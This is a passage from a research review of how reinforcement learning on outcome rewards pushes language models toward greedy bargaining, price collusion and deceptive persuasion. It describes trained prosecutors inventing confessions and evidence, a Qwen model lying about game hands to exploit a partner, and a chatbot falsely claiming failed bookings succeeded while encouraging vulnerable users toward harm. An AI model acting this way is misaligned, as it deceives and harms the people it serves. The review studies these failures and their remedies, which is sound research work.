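The increase in wins may have other causes, because a bidder that studies a lost contract can also learn to answer the client's needs more fully. The study's comparison supports this, since Gemini won every contract when the researchers told bidders to aim for truthful strategies as they reflected. However, those wins are not clear evidence that honesty works, because Gemini and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session under that instruction, compared with about 3.7 after neutral reflection.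 *Evolving Deception* interprets the higher number as more intense rhetoric, although it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

Deceptive strategies transferred better than honest ones. In nine new scenarios, Qwen won every contract with a strategy developed for deception and 67% with one developed for honesty. But these strategies are written in plain text, so an operator can read and delete them, whereas a habit that reinforcement learning has put into a model's weights is much harder to find and remove.

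### Why selfish play wins a prisoner's dilemma

In most bargaining, both sides can gain from a deal, which creates a different pressure from the one in hide-and-seek, a game of pure conflict. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the policy's reward, using the payoffs from Piche and colleagues.

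| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Policy cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Policy defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more in either column, but two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3. Let p be the probability that the policy cooperates and q the probability that its partner does. The policy's average reward is

J = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and its rate of change with respect to p is −(1 + q). This is negative for every possible q, so any training method that follows the slope of the reward makes the policy cooperate less, even when the partner always cooperates.

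Suppose both players cooperate with a probability of 0.8, which gives each an average reward of 2.76. A neural network computes its probability of cooperating, p, from an internal score θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). If its partner cooperates with probability q, the slope of its average reward with respect to θ is −p(1 − p)(1 + q), or −0.288. Changing θ by that amount lowers p from 0.8 to 0.75. If only one player took this step, its reward would rise to 2.85, but the partner is also training and takes the same step, so both get 2.69. Each update would improve a player's reward if its partner stayed the same, but together the updates make both worse off. Repeated steps take both probabilities toward zero and both rewards toward 1.

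GRPO also trains the model toward defection. If the partner cooperates and one rollout in a group of four defects, the rewards are 3, 3, 3 and 5. The defecting rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If the partner defects instead, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages are the same.

Repetition can change this if the partner retaliates in later rounds. A tit-for-tat player, for example, starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. Over ten rounds against this player, a policy that always cooperates earns 30 points and one that always defects earns 14, so training against it favors cooperation. This incentive is missing when both sides start without the habit of retaliating. Ordinary training also gives a player no credit for teaching its partner to reciprocate, because each update treats the partner's current behavior as fixed.

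### Every model family turned greedy

Language models might avoid this trap, since they start with human norms of fairness. Piche and colleagues tested models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three ten-round games. The models played against copies of themselves and were trained with GRPO, with each side rewarded only for its own points.

The simplest game was the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers never named it and called the two moves A and B, so that the models could not rely on a familiar strategy from their training data. In a second game, the players divided hats, books and balls without talking, and each could see what the items were worth to the other. The third, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. In each round, each player received a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each of ten coins was worth 10 points to the player with the winning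 hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sent one message, and then both claimed a number of coins at the same time. If the claims totaled more than ten, the coins were divided in proportion to the claims. The software revealed the hands and claims before the next round, so each player could see whether the other had lied about their hand.

The best joint strategy is to report hands truthfully and give all the coins to whoever values them more. Each player holds the winning hand half the time, so both would average 50 points per round. If both players always claim all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one, for an average of 27.5. Claiming more never reduces a player's share, so a selfish learner has no immediate reason to claim less.

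All the models converged on greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their scores began above the level that greedy play earns and drifted down to it. In the two division games, the Qwen models briefly scored above that level before falling to it. The Llama and Gemma models started below it and rose to it, so training improved their scores but left them far below what cooperation would have earned. The players who could see each other's values claimed every item, even those that were worth more to the other side.

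The outcome does not depend on the players knowing which round is the last, after which nobody can retaliate. Piche and colleagues found no difference when the length of the game was random.

### Honest words and greedy claims

In Trust-and-Split, the models that trained against themselves stated their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins. In another experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 updates, the Qwen model began to win at the larger model's expense, and its transcripts contained false statements. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it sometimes wrote that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and its partner should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, although it is well known that rock beats scissors. Its private reasoning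 worked through the arithmetic but did not consider whether the claim was true. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, ended in the same kind of exploitation after about 150 updates.

The rules of the game show how such a lie changes both players' scores. Assume that the frozen partner claims no coins when it judges that its hand has lost and all ten otherwise, and that the learner always claims ten. When the learner holds the winning hand, it gets all ten coins, worth 100 points. When it holds the losing hand and admits it, both claim ten, and the learner gets five coins, worth 5 points. If it lies and the partner accepts the lie, the learner gets ten coins, worth 10 points. The lie therefore raises the learner's score by 5 points and lowers its partner's by 50.

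Most of the learner's advantage therefore comes from claiming everything rather than from lying. Under these assumptions, a learner that claims everything but tells the truth averages 52.5 points, and one that also lies averages 55. The rollouts in a group share the same hands, so GRPO compares a lie directly with an honest message sent in the same position, and even this small gain is enough to reinforce lying.

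The same lie gains the model nothing against a greedy copy of itself, because the partner claims all ten coins whatever it reads. Honesty doesn't lower the model's reward either, so training doesn't push it away from its original habit of stating its hand correctly. In the earlier condition for lying, q (the chance that the other side believes the lie) no longer matters, because belief doesn't affect what the other side does.

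This does not explain why the player didn't learn to lie early in self-play, when the partner still responded to messages and a lie could have helped. Lying may have stopped being useful before the player could learn it. A lie helps only if the player also claims coins that are worth little to it, and by the time most rollouts contained such claims, the partner was making them too.

The contrast suggests that models learn to lie when their partner's choices depend on what they say and training doesn't change that. A frozen partner cannot learn to ignore what the model says, but a learning partner may. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' self-play runs, the sellers' measured honesty fell and some worthwhile deals were lost, perhaps because a seller in that game cannot trade until the buyer raises its offer, so the buyer's beliefs still matter. The evidence from Trust-and-Split is limited because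 Piche and colleagues describe both patterns from transcripts without counting the lies, and their frozen partner was also a different, larger model. Training the same Qwen model against a frozen copy of itself would show whether the freezing or the change of model matters.

### Rewarding reciprocity

An obvious remedy for greed is to reward both players for the sum of their points. In Trust-and-Split, two players trained this way averaged 49.9 points each, almost the maximum. But when one of them played against a greedy player, it earned 17.5 points and the greedy player earned 50.6. A cooperator that claimed all ten coins with a winning hand and none with a losing hand would have averaged 25 against the same opponent, so the trained cooperators probably conceded coins even when they held the winning hand.

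The remedy that Piche and colleagues adapted, Advantage Alignment, was originally designed for small networks. It teaches a model to treat its partner according to how well the game has been going for the model itself. Let A be the policy's own advantage on a given turn and B its partner's. Ordinary GRPO reinforces the words of turn t in proportion to A. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A(t) + βγ · B(t) · [γA(t−1) + γ²A(t−2) + …],

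where γ is slightly below 1, so that recent turns count more, and β sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and a generous move lowers the policy's advantage by half a point while raising its partner's by one point, so A(t) = −0.5 and B(t) = 1. If the policy's advantage was +1 on each of the last two turns, the bracket equals 1.71 and the total is about +1.04, so training reinforces the generous move. If it was −1 on both turns, the total is about −2.04, and training discourages the same move. Over many games, the policy learns to be generous only when its recent turns have gone well.

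The formula assumes that a partner chooses an action more often the more reward that action brings, so a policy that makes cooperation rewarding for its partner will get more cooperation. An earlier method, LOLA, modeled the partner's learning explicitly, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is too much for language models. Advantage Alignment only changes the number that multiplies each update. It needs the partner's rewards during training but not afterward.

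The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split over eight training runs.

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
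| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Against a greedy player, the models trained with Advantage Alignment earned only slightly less than greedy players earn from each other. In one transcript, a model retaliated after its partner claimed too much, then cooperated again once the partner did. In a stronger test, Piche and colleagues froze one of these models and trained a new selfish learner against it. A selfish learner had found a way to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, but this one found no way to exploit the frozen model and learned to cooperate. A frozen partner is therefore not always easy to exploit. If it reliably answers greed with greed, a learner does best by cooperating.

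An untrained model that was only told to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the two division games.

The method failed in two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs, which ended in greedy play and pulled the average down. If those two runs earned 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46. The weaker runs drifted from normal language and stopped following the required format. With the same settings, all three runs of a different model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down after roughly 400 updates and produced malformed text.

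The added term can also produce an unintended strategy. Because the term multiplies two advantages, a policy can learn to increase it by doing badly, since two negative advantages have a positive product. Piche and colleagues observed this when β was too large, and chose the smallest value that reliably prevented greedy play. Their models were still not purely reciprocal, because they took more than an equal share from players that always cooperated. This happened both in Trust-and-Split and in the game without messages, where they earned 134 points to the cooperator's 102.7. Designers who wanted reciprocity would have to decide whether taking advantage of a generous partner is acceptable.

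With β set to zero, every run turned greedy, even though half of its games were against earlier versions of the model. In the game without messages, removing those earlier opponents reduced the average score from 111 to 83, about the level of greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, removing the comparison of games with the same random seed had the largest effect, reducing the score from 41 to 27.

### When self-play made models more truthful

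Self-play with a selfish reward has also had the opposite result. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the game of books, hats and balls. In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers then fine-tuned the model on the conversations that scored above average. This method reinforces high-scoring games but doesn't penalize low-scoring ones.

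When each player was rewarded only for its own points, the model's average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 out of 10. When the reward was the sum of both players' points, the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.6 out of 19. GPT-4, a stronger model, checked the self-play messages for false statements about an item's value, impossible proposals and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of messages with these errors fell from 27% to 6% when each player was rewarded only for its own points.

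Most of the improvement came from learning to finish the game. Before training, the model reached a valid agreement with itself in 6.8% of games, often because it invented items or forgot its own values. After training, it reached agreement in 96.4% of games with itself and 76.5% of games with people. In the games the selfish model completed with people, scores did not rise with further training. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model learned to follow the rules and get its facts right, not to bargain better. Their measure of faulty messages counts lies and confused statements together, so it can't show whether lies became rarer.

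The game of books, hats and balls also discourages greed more than Trust-and-Split does. If both players claim everything, their proposals don't match and they get zero, whereas in Trust-and-Split they would still get half the coins each. In the prisoner's dilemma, the slope points toward selfishness at every value of q, but in the game of books, hats and balls, a greedy claim is rewarded only if the other player gives way. The designer's choice of rule for conflicting claims therefore affects how strongly training pushes toward greed.

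Liao and colleagues confirmed that conflict between the players matters. When they rewarded each player for its own points minus the other's, the model learned to reach agreements with itself but not with others. It did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests even the best versions routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

### Prices that stay high

Two selfish learners can also settle on an outcome that benefits them both at a third party's expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simulated firms set prices with Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. The programs could not communicate, yet they learned to charge well above the competitive price. If the researchers forced one to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both then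 returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment that kept the firms in line. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reproduced the high prices in 1,024 pairs of programs but found evidence against this interpretation. The rival reacted in the same way to a forced price increase, which punishment does not readily explain. As in the earlier study, a single price cut usually lost money once the rival had reacted (in 92% of the pairs). But a program could have earned 17.5% more on average by planning the best response to its rival's fixed strategy, which might mean departing from the high price more than once. The programs had stopped experimenting before they discovered such plans. When the researchers stopped the programs from learning and gave them new partners, the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level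 shrank by 80%, so the high prices depended on which programs had trained together. Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of repetitions to learn high prices, but *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) shows that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster in some runs. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations, where margins in local markets with two competitors rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

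## Persuasion when the reward is a change of belief

In bargaining, a false claim increases a model's reward only if it moves the price, and a tough offer can often move the price just as well. In persuasion, the reward is the change in the listener's stated belief. The model can't make offers, so it can only use words to change that belief.

A reward for changing a listener's belief gives equal credit to a sound argument and an invented witness if they change the belief by the same amount. Training then favors whichever changes it more, provided that it appears often enough in the rollouts. Sound arguments are at a disadvantage because the facts of a case limit their number and strength, while a model can always invent another fact.

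Inventing facts to persuade a listener can also be safer than lying in a negotiation, where a lie may lose the deal. Suppose the listener accepts an invented fact with probability q. The listener's belief rises by d if the listener accepts the fact and falls by c if not. Training reinforces the invention when qd > (1 − q)c. If the listener cannot check facts and is told to trust the speaker's evidence, q is close to 1.

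### What a rational listener would allow

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, start from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. The receiver knows this rule and updates its belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence.

Suppose 10 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a juror convicts whenever it puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 or more. Without evidence, it convicts nobody. The prosecutor then commits to a test that flags all 10 guilty defendants and 10 of the 90 innocent ones. Each flagged defendant has a 0.5 probability of being guilty, so the juror convicts all 20, twice the number who are guilty, even though nobody has lied to it.

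The juror's average belief is still 0.1, since it is 0.5 for 20 defendants and 0 for the other 80. Economists call this condition, in which the average belief does not change, Bayes plausibility. It holds for any disclosure rule, even one that includes lies, as long as the juror knows the rule and starts from the true share of guilty defendants. A prosecutor can profit from a rational juror if the fee is paid per conviction, but not if it depends on the average change in belief.

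If a sender produces a large average belief shift, either the listener's starting belief was wrong for the cases at hand or the listener trusts the sender too much. Both probably apply in the Old Bailey game of Wei and colleagues. The stubborn juror's starting belief of 0.1 comes from its instructions, not from the share of defendants who were guilty, so honest evidence should often raise it. The instructions also describe any evidence the prosecutor reveals as reliable, which probably makes the juror too trusting.

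### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

Wei and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to act as prosecutors on 1,121 trials and tested them on another 100. A larger, frozen Qwen model played the juror. Over 100 training updates, the average belief shift of the stubborn juror rose from 0.49 to 0.86 with the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 with the larger one. This juror started with a belief in guilt of 0.1, so the largest possible shift was 0.9, and the trained prosecutors left it almost certain of guilt.

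Fabrication grew faster than persuasion during training. With the stubborn juror, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per game before training and more than six afterward. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by over 25%. The largest increases were in giving false information, misrepresenting real evidence, and telling the juror what to believe.

In one test case, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a bag of clothes from a sailor they had invited to supper. A constable had found the clothes under a bed in a back room. After the first speech by the prosecutor, a trained 4-billion-parameter model, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and noted that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In its second speech, the prosecutor produced a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put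 them under the bed. Don't tell." It also cited surveillance video from the public house, although the case comes from a collection of trials that ends in 1913. Neither item was in the evidence, and the juror's stated doubts had in effect guided what the prosecutor invented.

The smaller prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of test games after training with the neutral juror, and in almost all of them after training with the stubborn one. Bayes' rule may explain the difference. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by a factor that reflects its strength. Suppose the real evidence multiplies the odds by 9. It then raises a neutral juror's probability of guilt from 0.5 to 0.9 and a stubborn juror's from 0.1 to 0.5. An invented confession that multiplies the odds by another 20 adds only 0.09 with the neutral juror but 0.45 with the stubborn one. The stubborn juror's instructions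 also require overwhelming proof and tell it to discount weak or rhetorical arguments. High standards of proof protect a listener who can check the evidence, but this juror could not, and its standards increased the reward for strong inventions.

The trained 8-billion-parameter prosecutor kept inventing evidence even when there was little reward left to gain. In a forgery trial, the juror's estimated probability of guilt was already 0.92 before the third speech, but the prosecutor still invented a forensic examiner's testimony, bank records and a confession under oath. The standard GRPO calculation may help explain this, because it divides each reward's difference from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation. If three rollouts end at 0.92 and a fourth at 0.98, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if the other three had ended at 0.3. A small improvement can therefore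 affect an update as much as a large one.

After training, both prosecutors also made substantially more false claims in two tasks that were not part of the training, and the larger one more than doubled its count. In one task, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist persuades a patient to change habits. The nutrition task is a narrow test, since all 28 of its games draw on the same five facts. But the result resembles that of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery seller, which became less honest in sales it had not trained on.

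### Which tactics moved the juror

Wei and colleagues also examined which of the 42 strategies in their taxonomy were associated with larger belief shifts. They collected 8,800 games with the stubborn juror, varying the prosecutor's instructions. Some instructions gave no advice on strategy, some listed all 42, and some ordered the model to use only one. Because some cases have stronger evidence and some instructions produce better speeches, the researchers subtracted the average effects of the case, the model and the type of instructions before correlating each strategy with the juror's final belief.

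Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations, and training increased these tactics the most. Logical appeals and anchoring on a first number also correlated positively, so honest persuasion could earn reward too. Wei and colleagues conclude that training could reinforce whichever effective tactics were easiest to find.

The formula for a tactic's average advantage, d(1 − q)/s, where q is the fraction of rollouts that contain the tactic, may explain why the false claims grew. Most prosecution speeches probably contain some logical appeal before training, so there are few rollouts without one for comparison and little room for growth. Invented evidence can keep increasing because a speech with three false items can compete with one that has two.

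The correlations don't prove that these tactics caused the belief shifts. The prosecutor sees the juror's stated belief between speeches, and a claim that guilt is now over 90% likely is more natural when the juror is already close to that figure. A high belief may therefore lead to belief coercion as well as result from it. If the prosecutor resorts to inventing evidence when the juror resists, the correlation could instead understate that tactic's effect. The same model also serves as both the juror and the judge that labels the strategies, so a forceful passage may affect both its stated belief and its labels.

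### Lies or mistakes

In the private reasoning from the Gutteridge case, the prosecutor identifies the kind of evidence that would convince the juror and then treats the note as though it were in the record, without describing it as an invention. The prosecutor could be lying or confusing useful evidence with available evidence.

To separate the two, Wei and colleagues used the test described earlier, asking the model about invented claims both outside the conversation and in its role. They took 100 claims from each of three stages of training (the start, update 50 and update 100) and tested the model from each stage on all 300.

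Claims the model made later in training were easier to recognize as false, whichever version of the model judged them. But later versions were worse at recognizing that the same claims were false, and models made more errors in the prosecutor's role than outside it. Wei and colleagues infer from these results that some of the fabrication is hallucination rather than deception.

Because these tests contained only claims that the judge had labeled false, they can't show whether a model has lost the ability to tell true claims from false ones or just answers "true" more often. A prosecutor trained to assert guilt might well do the latter. The labels are also imperfect. One example involves Francis Smith, who stood trial for murder in 1804 after a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The judge labeled as false the claim that nobody reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing, even though its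 instructions exclude statements about missing evidence from the list of inventions.

### Instructions, examples and penalties

The plain instructions already asked the prosecutor to be honest. Wei and colleagues tried also defining all 42 strategies and forbidding the 11 misaligned ones. Before reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one.

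They then added a step before reinforcement learning, training the models to imitate 614 games in which the judge had found no misaligned strategy. The reductions were 19.2% and 27.2% when the models imitated their own games, and 45.1% and 16.4% when they imitated games from GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the benefit faded once the models trained on belief shift alone, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others.

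One transcript with the expanded instructions is from the trial of Samuel Harvey for assaulting the attorney Tawney. The prosecutor resolves in its private reasoning to make no false claims, then presents a nonexistent letter by Tawney's secretary. The speech dates the letter to November 1, 1849, "just one week before the assault," but the assault took place on November 3. It also offers the letter as proof that Harvey threatened Tawney, although the quoted text is a warning addressed to Harvey.

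Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues trained for 200 updates and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that the judge found in a game. The table shows the results with the expanded instructions.

| Preparation | Model | Misaligned strategies per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 4B | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Instructions only | 8B | −55.3% | +26.0% |
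| GPT-5.4-mini examples | 4B | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini examples | 8B | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Models trained with the penalty still became more persuasive, but by much less than those trained without it. Training on belief shift alone had raised persuasiveness by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, although those runs used the plain instructions. The penalized models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini had about the same balance between persuasion and misalignment as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

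In the Gutteridge case, the penalized 4-billion-parameter prosecutor mostly kept to the constable's testimony and the defendants' own statements. The juror's belief still rose to 0.35 after the first speech and 0.82 after the second, enough to convict. Both speeches left out the testimony of Ackerman's wife, who had carried the bag to her own bed and didn't know how it reached the back room. Leaving out evidence that helps the defense is not one of the 11 misaligned strategies, so it isn't penalized.

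The penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones, perhaps because it subtracts a flat 0.3 per game for each strategy, however often the prosecutor uses it. Inventing six items is therefore penalized no more than inventing one. If a false confession raises the juror's belief by 0.45, as in the earlier calculation, it still adds 0.15 to the reward after the penalty. Telling the juror what to conclude is unlikely to raise belief by the 0.3 needed to offset the penalty. A natural next test would be to penalize each invented item separately.

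Wei and colleagues also tried to improve the prosecutor's ability to recognize false evidence. They trained it on belief shift and, at the same time, on labeling evidence as true or false. The true examples were real evidence and paraphrases of it, and the false ones were previously invented evidence and real evidence with one detail changed. This variety kept the model from relying on length or style. It learned to recognize invented evidence almost perfectly, yet used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before.

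This result counts against hallucination as the main cause, since a model that invented evidence only because it couldn't recognize it as false should have improved. But the measure records only whether a game contained any false information, so it would miss a drop from six invented items to two. The penalized models used fewer misaligned strategies without becoming much better at recognizing false claims. Recognizing a false claim when asked and refraining from making one seem to be largely separate skills.

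### Competing for an audience

El and Zou use the term "Moloch's Bargain" for competitive success that comes with a loss of honesty and safety. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. The models learned to imitate the messages that a simulated audience preferred and, in a second version, also to predict the audience's comments.

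El and Zou trained each model on one set of winning pitches, made by keeping the winner from each random pair. This applies much weaker pressure than 100 updates of GRPO. If 10% of a model's pitches exaggerate, and an exaggerated pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time, exaggerated pitches make up only 11.8% of the winners.

The table gives the results for false or unsupported content. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points. A GPT-4o judge checked about 1,000 messages from each model.

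| Task | Model | Training | Gain | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Winners | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen | Winners and comments | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | Winners | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Winners and comments | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | Winners | 2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen | Winners and comments | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
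| Elections | Llama | Winners | 4.16 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Llama | Winners and comments | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | Winners | 5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Winners and comments | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Winners | 2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama | Winners and comments | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look simpler than it is by combining results from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained on winners alone and the second from Llama trained on comments as well. With training on winners alone, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist language. Only the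 social media figures all come from the same model and method.

The relative increases also start from low rates. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation means the judge flagged about 15 pitches in 1,024 instead of 9, and this increase came with almost no gain in sales. Llama became much more successful in sales with hardly any more misrepresentation, and on social media its disinformation fell as its win rate rose. El and Zou find a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in 8 of 10 comparisons, but each comparison has at most three data points: the untrained model and its two trained versions.

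The judge's questions about elections and social media were also narrow, defining "disinformation" as any number or quantity that the source did not contain. A post about a bombing in Quetta counted because it gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78, but an invented quotation without numbers would not have. The sales question covered deceptive practices more broadly. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description did not name the material.

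When El and Zou described the audience by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by short biographies, the models' gains persisted but some of the harms did not. Sales misrepresentation still rose by 18.0% on average and populist language by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by 5.7%. Compared with the Old Bailey results, these are weak evidence that competition for an audience makes models dishonest, though they show that it can.

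### Singling out vulnerable users

A model can also treat people very differently without this showing in its average reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the standard early demonstration. It trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users, with repeated rounds of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. The reward was a user's thumbs-up rather than a change of belief, but the model could get it by changing what the user believed. In one task, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

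In another task, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as a wish to take drugs again. Vulnerable users approved when the chatbot encouraged them to act on these desires, and the rest approved of responsible advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while responding properly to the other 98%.

The reward favors this behavior. The model's input includes each user's background, so training can teach it to reply differently to gullible and independent users. It earns the highest average reward by giving harmful advice to the 2% who prefer it and good advice to the other 98%, because giving everyone the same advice would lose one group's approval. A persuader trained with many kinds of listener has the same incentive to identify those who will accept invented evidence.

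The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. They used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Adding general safety data had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests for flattery and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the harmful behavior before the safety data was added.

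The vulnerable users were simulated and designed to approve of harmful replies, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are. It does show that a model can learn to find them. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users would reward bad advice.

### What training adds to a small persuader

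Outcome-only training does not always produce a strong persuader. Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to change how strongly a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama supported or opposed claims from collections of human debates, measured on a seven-point scale. Training with either PPO or GRPO raised the average shift over three rounds from 0.21 points to 0.38. With a single message, the average rose from −0.01 to 0.03. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, moved the same listener by 1.27 points over three rounds.

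Some of the skill carried over to other listeners. Training the persuader with PPO raised the average change in belief over three rounds from 1.34 to 1.67 for a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.86 for a Qwen model. But the choice of listener mattered more than the training. The untrained persuader changed Mistral's belief more than three times as much as the trained one changed Llama's.

According to a language model's classification of the messages, the persuaders relied mainly on evidence, credibility and descriptions of impact. Cheng and You read this as persuasion through information. But the classification covers only the type of appeal, not whether the evidence is true, so the invented note in the Gutteridge case would count as evidence. Wei and colleagues chose trial records for their own study because the debate topics have no fixed list of facts to check claims against.

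Newer training methods may produce larger gains in persuasion. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that rewards each turn of a conversation according to how much it changes the listener model's internal belief. It reports better persuasion than with a single reward at the end, including with listeners that were not used in training. The per-turn reward identifies which turns moved the listener, but it does not measure whether they were honest. In the Gutteridge case, the second speech would be rewarded separately for the false confession.

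### Do simulated listeners react like people?

All of these models were trained with simulated listeners, and tactics that work on a model might fail with people. El and Zou tested whether the sales results held with people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the untrained Llama model and one by the version trained on winners and comments, and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience.

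The match is encouraging for simulation but less precise than it looks, because the significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people who judged only 49 pairs of descriptions. The result also does not show that false claims persuaded people. The judge found misrepresentation in 2.6% of this model's pitches, which is far too few to explain the preference. The participants also could not check the descriptions against a real product.

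Other comparisons between models and people are less favorable. Chen, Chen and Li (*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, 2026) tested eight models on replies from an online forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their view. The models read 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, and judged whether each reply had changed the original poster's mind. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. It was lowest for GPT-4o-mini, which played the shoppers and voters in El and Zou's study. Some of those characters were also unusual stand-ins for the public, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

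The models agreed with one another much more than with people. Both models and people favored longer replies and replies with links. But people responded more to new ideas and confident language, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Models also gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. A persuader trained with model listeners may therefore learn to cite experts and documents more than it would if trained with people.

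The most damaging error a listener can make in training is ranking arguments incorrectly, because training then reinforces the wrong speeches. GRPO compares speeches with others from the same starting point, so a listener that overstates every change of belief by the same amount does no harm. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who had read online comments on three topics. The models' simulated beliefs changed more often than people's did but by smaller amounts, and the models failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them.

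Models can also be easy to mislead. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o faced three rounds of misleading arguments about difficult exam questions. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 27% because it abandoned about half of its correct answers. A persuader that trains with such a listener will often be rewarded for false arguments.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, propose training with a wider range of listeners. Their simulated jurors, who use the same Old Bailey records, follow different mathematical rules for changing their minds. A cautious juror, for example, moves only part of the way to the belief that Bayes' rule gives:

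new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian belief

With χ = 0.5, evidence that should move a juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.9 moves it only to 0.5. Small persuaders trained with several kinds of juror changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only with Bayesian jurors, even when GPT-5-mini was the listener. Training with varied jurors makes the persuader more effective with unfamiliar listeners, but none of the jurors' rules for updating beliefs lets them check whether the evidence exists.

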